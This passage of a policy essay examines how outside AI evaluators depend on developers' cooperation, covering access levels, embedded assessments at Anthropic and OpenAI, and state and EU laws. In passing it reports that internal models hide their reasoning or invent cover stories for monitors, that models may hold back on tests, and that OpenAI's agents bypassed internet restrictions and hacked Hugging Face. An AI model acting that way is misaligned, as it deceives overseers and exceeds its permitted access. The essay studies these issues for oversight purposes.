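Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September, the month in which Amodei called current models a gold mine. By 4 November, anyone with the hardware could download a model of roughly equal ability. That two-month delay matters little for many research questions, such as why models deceive people or whether a training method makes them more honest.

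The wait is a much bigger problem for a body that wants to give warning. UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before everyone has access to similar abilities without safeguards. An evaluator that could study only open-weight models would discover a new hacking ability just as that time ran out.

### Models that exist but are out of reach

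All these lags are measured from the best public model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A frontier model can exist without being available to outsiders. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. During those months, outside evaluators could neither pay to use it nor download it.

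The difference is larger in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that these models are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. People inside and outside the companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

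Mills's sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence for stronger internal models is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Neither company denied Mills's main point in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

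If Anthropic is right about that, withholding a model removes some risks, such as criminals using it, but leaves others that outsiders can't examine. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. An evaluator such as Apollo Research would very much want to study this behaviour.

The imagined nonprofit that tests for hacking could work as a paying customer even if every developer refused to cooperate with it, but only while companies sold their best models. If companies kept those models internal, the same refusals would end its work on the frontier. It would still need the models to exist, but it would also need developers to cooperate, so its existence dependence would have become cooperation dependence without any change in its methods or aims.

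Outsiders would still have a few ways to learn about hidden models. According to Mills, some people expect companies to offer their internal models' abilities through products for business or science. Such products might let customers see a model's answers without letting anyone test it freely. Outsiders can also learn about a hidden model when it causes harm. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to unreleased models. Amodei describes the incident as a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Open-weight models would also remain available as long as their developers kept publishing them and governments allowed it. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

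Two METR publications from November 2026 show what an evaluator gives up when the evidence is inside a company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and disclose whether they relied on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Fifteen days later, Kinniment and colleagues published their time horizons for public models. Readers can check those results by paying to use the models and running their own tests, but they have no comparable way to check the assessment of Anthropic.

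## Dependence on cooperation from at least one developer

METR timed public models on hard tasks without needing anyone's permission, but it needed Anthropic's help to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders could have roughly estimated the speed-up from public test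 scores, but they had little way of telling how much of it came from AI.

### What only a developer can give

Only a developer can give evaluators access to a model it has not released. Evaluators also want developers to share versions of released models without the safeguards, because they can't tell from a model's refusal to write a computer virus whether it is able to write one. Many models produce long reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. The raw reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it held back.

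Training records help explain where a model's behaviour came from. Apollo Research, for example, wants to know whether OpenAI's training rewards models for working against their developer's intentions, and a finished model's answers are poor evidence of what produced them. Logs of internal use show what a company's AI agents did on real projects, where they had less reason to suspect a test. Employees can explain which of these records matter and mention problems that nobody wrote down.

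Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating that incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A developer can therefore allow investigators on site and still withhold some of what they most need.

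Inside access can matter even when a company has published its own account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. It let METR read a private version, which gave a central estimate only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording may have been accurate, but it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.3.

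METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public version of the Risk Report would have found that much harder to argue.

### Three levels of access

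Developers can cooperate to different degrees. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed terms for describing these differences in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work, and define three levels, AL1 to AL3, by how much access and information an evaluator gets.

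| Level | What the evaluator gets | Questions it can help answer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the raw reasoning; minimal information about the model | Does the model show a dangerous ability or an obvious weakness when someone looks for one? | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also sees some of the model's internal numbers; substantial information | How capable is the model when testers try hard to bring out its abilities? | A large jump in ability |
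| AL3 | Sees all the model's internal workings and can train it further; comprehensive information | Does the model have abilities that its answers don't reveal, and how much risk does it pose overall? | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

The internal numbers help testers measure how likely a rare answer is. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester with AL1 access who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester with AL2 access may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each successive word. Multiplying those probabilities gives the chance of the whole answer, even if the model never produces it.

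AL3 access would also let the tester retrain the model. If a small amount of training brings out an ability that the model's answers never showed, the model was probably close to having it already.

Charnock and colleagues note that many evaluators have only been able to send prompts and read answers, and have usually had only days to do it. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with no early access get their results too late to influence the release decision.

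Developers have some good reasons to give less access than evaluators want. A tester who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and a model without safeguards could help a dishonest tester commit a crime. Supervising visitors also takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a designated contact person. Still, a company that fears an embarrassing result can give the same reasons, and an outsider will often struggle to tell whether the company is sincere.

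The three levels were designed for tests of dangerous abilities. They help less with questions about a company's conduct, such as whether anyone would notice if its internal AI agents misbehaved.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

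METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. As a courtesy, METR sent all four companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The pilot gave METR considerably more freedom than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

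METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations at the time, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, which makes it easier to guess what it would have lost if all four companies had refused to cooperate. It could still have estimated the agents' means, or abilities, from public models, though with some delay. Its evidence about motive would have been weaker without the raw reasoning. Opportunity depends on each company's safeguards, and METR would have known little about those beyond what the companies chose to publish. If only one company had refused, METR would have known much less about that company, but could probably have reached similar general conclusions from the other three.

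Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. This could have made the industry look safer than it was, because the company with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave, and the report would have left it out. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a specific redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without specific notice.

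METR explains in a footnote that it accepted these terms because its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". It says this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way, and gives the silent exit as an example. It also set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

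Leaving out weak, marginal claims is a minor concession, since a careful author would often do so whoever they were about. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger one, because a legislator or a large customer might want to know which company monitors its agents worst. METR's evidence may not have been good enough to support a ranking, but the companies' feelings should not have affected whether METR tried to make one.

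### Working inside the companies

METR first tried an embedded assessment on a small scale in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR's *Updates* page lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses, so the companies had something to gain from them too.

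The companies announced larger arrangements that autumn, after Amodei and then Altman had promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. It explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so the evaluators would see the sensitive material and report their reasoned conclusions.

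EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) adds that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

OpenAI chose four evaluators and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study whether models try to undermine the systems meant to keep them under control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The table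 compares the rules for these two pilots with those for METR at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Training, testing and internal use of models | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
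| Other rules on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs confirmation or independent evidence for anything it learns from staff | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they significantly affected its conclusions |

METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, are the other two evaluators at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities within the agreed limits. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns,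 but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees, but it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This requirement protects readers from one employee's mistake or exaggeration, but it also makes it harder to use a true but embarrassing remark, especially if no document supports it. Apollo can at least tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

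The restriction on Transluce is more serious. OpenAI will let it study at least one internal-only model, but Transluce will not tell the public anything about how that model behaved. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be able to act on them, but an outside body could not use them as evidence for a norm. Because developers' unreleased models are now much stronger than their public ones, the restriction may keep some of the most important results from the public.

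OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot at all and thinks it chose credible partners.

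### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators had already said what they wanted. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, attracted more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. It set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. The company should not own them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
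2. Each company should admit several organisations with different kinds of expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak freely to the board. Redactions should be subject to a time limit and should protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
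5. Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees doing similar work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The announced terms are fairly good on payment and variety. METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the companies provide the computing. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Goodfire is a less reassuring case because, according to a news report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire rejected the idea.

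Anthropic's access terms are close to the letter's, while OpenAI's fall well short. Transluce's right to take concerns directly to the board's committee partly meets the third condition, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the letter would allow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. By that standard, a six-week visit is only a start, as Transluce acknowledges.

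METR's acceleration study is a poor test of Anthropic's new terms because it began in August, two months before the company announced them, under terms that gave Anthropic a much broader right to redact. METR could still publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The new terms limit redaction to narrower categories, but these still include model architecture, so Anthropic might have been able to remove a good deal of the same material.

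A House of Commons committee has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that these concerns did not rule out giving the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Even after an independent body has done the work, the committee needs Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence, as METR did.

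In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this kind of secrecy is a problem for safety standards in general. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accounting methods are settled, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore worries that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers first have to argue over the evidence and develop better methods, which they can't do if only a few evaluators have seen the evidence.

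### Whether evaluators who need goodwill serve the companies

Many critics think evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill will end up serving the companies' interests. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw. Gyges finds the idea of METR as a meaningful check so implausible that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

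Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. Those terms address part of the criticism, since METR can publish over the company's objections and say when it considers a redaction unjustified. They offer less protection against METR losing access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a damaging report, METR could object publicly but could not force Anthropic to restore access. The social ties are a separate problem and could remain even if a law guaranteed METR's access.

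Evaluators can cite their record as evidence of their independence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR revised its review in response. METR (2026) published both versions and explained the differences. METR would hardly have done this if it existed only to flatter Anthropic, and Anthropic still gave it much greater access a few months later.

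This is fairly good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic without Anthropic ending its cooperation. But METR's criticism in May was that Anthropic had argued badly for its conclusion, and in November METR still agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Neither review shows what would happen if METR told the public that a company's most profitable model was too dangerous to use. Published reviews also can't show which criticisms evaluators softened or never made, although METR's footnote gives some idea.

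Evaluators also reply that they disclose the limits on their work. Apollo insisted on the right to explain its conditions publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", and Transluce will publish a full account of the terms it worked under. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it can't supply the missing evidence. An evaluator may also struggle to recognise its own reluctance to offend the developer. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more thorough assessment, and it will probably be finishing its report on the pilot at about the time it needs OpenAI to agree to the details.

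### Whether several willing developers weaken the hold of any one

METR is in a stronger position than this criticism may suggest, because several developers want its help. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who says the organisation is struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. If one company shut it out, METR would still have money and plenty of other work.

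Emerson's account of power predicts that this will reduce each company's influence, and METR's terms have improved. Within about a year, METR went from submitting some reports for approval to publishing without a company veto. But the Hugging Face hack and a series of similar incidents also increased public pressure on the companies during that time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from METR having more choice.

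METR's work is spread unevenly among the companies willing to cooperate with it. For October 2025 to early November 2026, its updates page lists seven reviews, tests or evaluations involving Anthropic alone and three involving OpenAI alone, but none involving only Google or only Meta. Losing Anthropic's cooperation would therefore disrupt METR's work far more than losing Meta's.

Cooperation from a second developer also can't replace cooperation from the first when the question is about the first one's conduct. If METR wants to know whether Anthropic crossed its own warning threshold, working with OpenAI won't help.

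Even so, experience at several companies could help an evaluator interpret what it finds at one of them. When METR used Anthropic's own index of model abilities, it estimated that the company's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. An evaluator that had seen how the other companies train their models would be better able to judge between these explanations.

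Working with many companies also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another, so each new developer it works with may make the existing ones more guarded. The companies also watch how evaluators treat their competitors. If a harsh report about Meta made Google and OpenAI nervous, METR would risk all three relationships, and working with three developers would protect it less than it seemed to.

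Companies can also choose among evaluators. OpenAI engaged four at once, and a company that finds one too demanding can give more of the work to the others. The Forum's letter looks like a first step towards evaluators acting together, but people signed it as individuals, and it binds nobody. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in September, and in November Transluce accepted terms that fell short of it. If all four evaluators had held out together, they might have got better terms, but they might also have got no access, since, as Mowshowitz points out, no one was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

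## Whether law can replace voluntary cooperation

The evaluators gained access to Anthropic and OpenAI on the companies' terms because no law gave them a right to it. If legislators require companies to admit outside assessors, evaluators' dependence on goodwill will prove to be a result of weak law rather than a lasting feature of their work. By December 2026, legislators had only begun to do this. The European Union can demand access to models sold in Europe, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. California and New York require companies to publish and report information, but not to admit anyone.

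### Cooperation under pressure

A company may admit evaluators because its managers want outside criticism, or because they fear bad publicity, lost customers or a harsher law if they refuse. Only the first is free consent, but outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. Kalkar and colleagues describe the embedding pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September as a response to "mounting public and political pressure". Amodei presented Anthropic's as a way to check that developers follow their own stated practices. Both accounts may be right, but consent given under pressure may lapse when the public loses interest, so an evaluator would want to know which reason matters more.

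The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a clear case of pressure without law. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

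The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls should track what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems they were never meant to touch.
2. An internal team should check that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

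The White House accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The six companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so signing may have required little change from them. Signing is also weak evidence of their motives, since Meta and xAI signed the same text as Anthropic.

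The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

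The government has also been sterner. In October its AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But companies have reason to doubt the threat, because a month earlier a White House official had told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that the leading companies needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted, and were free to hold back their own models if they thought the situation was that dire.

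### The laws as they stand

The table shows what each law requires. The EU has two rows because its code of practice works quite differently from the powers of its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

| Rule | Who must admit whom | To what | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it must use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Tests of their riskiest models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | None of its own; fines come from the AI Act |
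| EU AI Act, AI Office powers | Any company selling a general-purpose model in the EU must admit the Office or experts it appoints | The model, including its source code if the Office asks | 2 August 2026 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
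| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor | A yearly check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks | 1 January 2028 for audits | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, but the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code, which a company can sign as one way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A signatory can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta declined to sign in 2025. It must still comply with the Act, but it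 can try to show its compliance another way.

The AI Office's own powers don't depend on anyone's signature. If a company's written answers don't establish whether it complies, or if the Office suspects a serious risk across the EU, the Office can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. METR could gain access this way without asking the developer, but only if the Office chose it. The fines are also large enough to matter. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, 200 times Illinois's maximum fine for one repeat violation.

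The main weakness of the EU's powers is that the Act covers models that companies place on the European market. Its authority over models that companies keep for their own use is much less certain, and companies now withhold their strongest models from release, at least for a time.

The American state laws deal with internal models more directly. The largest developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Illinois will require the same, but the developers carry out these assessments themselves. The California and New York laws also require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, so outside bodies that work from published documents, such as the ratings group imagined earlier, would keep some of their material even if the most open developer disappeared. The framework has to explain how the company uses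 third parties to assess its risks, but a company can comply by describing a very small role for them.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which requires developers to be audited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the audit as a duty with no equivalent in California or New York. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send them to the state.

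The law does not give any particular evaluator a right of access. Each developer picks its own auditor, who checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. An evaluator that a company dislikes may therefore be no better off in 2028 than it is now. METR takes no money from AI companies, so even if a developer picked it, it would have to audit for free, find someone else to pay or change its policy.

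Evaluators as a group should be better off, though. OpenAI can now respond to a demanding evaluator by going without one, but from 2028 it won't be able to. That would make any joint refusal by evaluators to work below certain terms more effective, although the company could still look for a less serious auditor. Illinois makes that fairly easy unless it is strict about who counts as qualified.

Kalkar and colleagues describe SB 813, a bill that California's legislature passed in September 2026. It lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers to use designated organisations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress has not passed, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation with a federal licence.

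### What compulsion cannot easily supply

A law can require a developer to admit evaluators and hand over documents, but it has more trouble making employees explain those documents. Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly build up. Suppose an auditor demands the records of a training run and receives millions of lines of figures labeled with the engineers' private abbreviations. The developer has complied, but the auditor may learn less from a month with the records than from an hour with the person who ran the training.

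Evaluators often need engineering help too. Company staff have to get an unreleased model running for them, produce a version without safeguards and fix whatever breaks. A company that resented an order to cooperate could do all of this slowly without clearly violating it.

Candour is even harder to compel by law. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Every auditor therefore has to trust the developer to some extent, whether the audit is voluntary or required by law. Legislators can punish lies, and California already bans materially false statements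 about catastrophic risk. But it would be hard to punish an employee for not mentioning a worry that no auditor thought to ask about.

Forcing companies to cooperate may make their staff less candid. If a regulator can use an engineer's remark in an enforcement case, the company's lawyers will want to sit in on the interview. An invited evaluator with no power to punish anyone might learn more.

Laws are also slow. About eighteen months will pass between Pritzker's signature and the start of the audit duty. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured for public models, it would grow about 30-fold in that period. It would grow tenfold between yearly audits and about threefold between the six-monthly assessments in the federal bill. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate, but even at half that rate, a company would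 be rather different a year after its audit. Anthropic, by comparison, began giving METR employee-like access within weeks of Amodei's promise.

These advantages of voluntary cooperation are real, but an evaluator should compare legal compulsion with the cooperation it actually gets, which may be only a few days with a new model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, says that even the government's testers at CAISI lack the time and access to test models rigorously, and recommends that policymakers standardise access. A company legally required to give access might easily provide more, even reluctantly, than one that volunteers five days.

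Financial audit shows how a law can obtain explanations without ordering anyone to be helpful. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it as a model, partly because companies already show their auditors sensitive information under strict controls. A listed company in the United States has to file audited accounts each year. It chooses and pays its auditor, much as a developer will in Illinois. But if the auditor refuses to approve the accounts, the company may find it hard to borrow or to keep its shares on the exchange. Its accountants therefore have a strong reason to explain any entry the auditor doesn't understand.

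Illinois has copied the yearly visit without most of this pressure. A developer that receives a bad audit can still release its model, though it may face embarrassment and a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. A law that made release depend on a satisfactory audit would give engineers a much stronger reason to help auditors. It would also give auditors great power over a young industry when, as Cotra argues, they have no settled methods for measuring some of the most important risks. A mistaken auditor could delay a harmless and useful product or approve a dangerous one.

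Financial audit also shows the danger of letting companies choose their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

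Law and voluntary cooperation can also work together. A legal minimum would let an evaluator keep some access after a dispute with a developer, while a willing developer could still offer more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work and cannot replace it. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but someone inside the company does still have to understand the system.

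### Evidence that reaches outsiders without consent

Some information gets out of a company even when its managers object, most obviously through employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and California and Illinois have since passed laws to protect whistleblowers. An employee can reveal a problem that no evaluator knew to ask about. On the day of the accord, for example, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator could not have discovered those warnings by testing the models.

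Still, an employee sees only part of a company and may misjudge it. Even if the law protects employees who speak up, evaluators can't plan their work around someone risking a career to help them.

Courts can order a company to hand over evidence. In November 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company, over its objections, to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. That is far more than most evaluators see. But a litigant gets only evidence relevant to its case, often after years of argument, and often has to keep it confidential. Illinois's new law also limits this route because only the attorney general can enforce it, so someone harmed by a frontier model would have to sue under another law.

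Incidents can also give outsiders evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Part of the attack took place on Hugging Face's computers, so OpenAI did not control all the evidence. A developer can much more easily keep quiet about an incident if its agents misbehave only on its own machines.

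Hugging Face's computers could show what the agents did there, but not how OpenAI had trained them or why its safeguards failed. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate those questions, and even on site they could not question the model involved. So the incident made it hard for OpenAI to refuse an inquiry, but the company still controlled much of what the investigators could find.

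The inquiry also raised doubts about the investigators' independence. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. A regulator might have trouble finding investigators without such ties in a field this small, but it could at least choose them without the approval of the company under investigation.

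New reporting laws should make it harder to hide incidents that no outsider notices. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California already requires reports within 15 days. But the reports go to state officials, who may not pass them on to evaluators, and a company can't report incidents that its own monitoring missed.

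### Whether such laws need the industry's support

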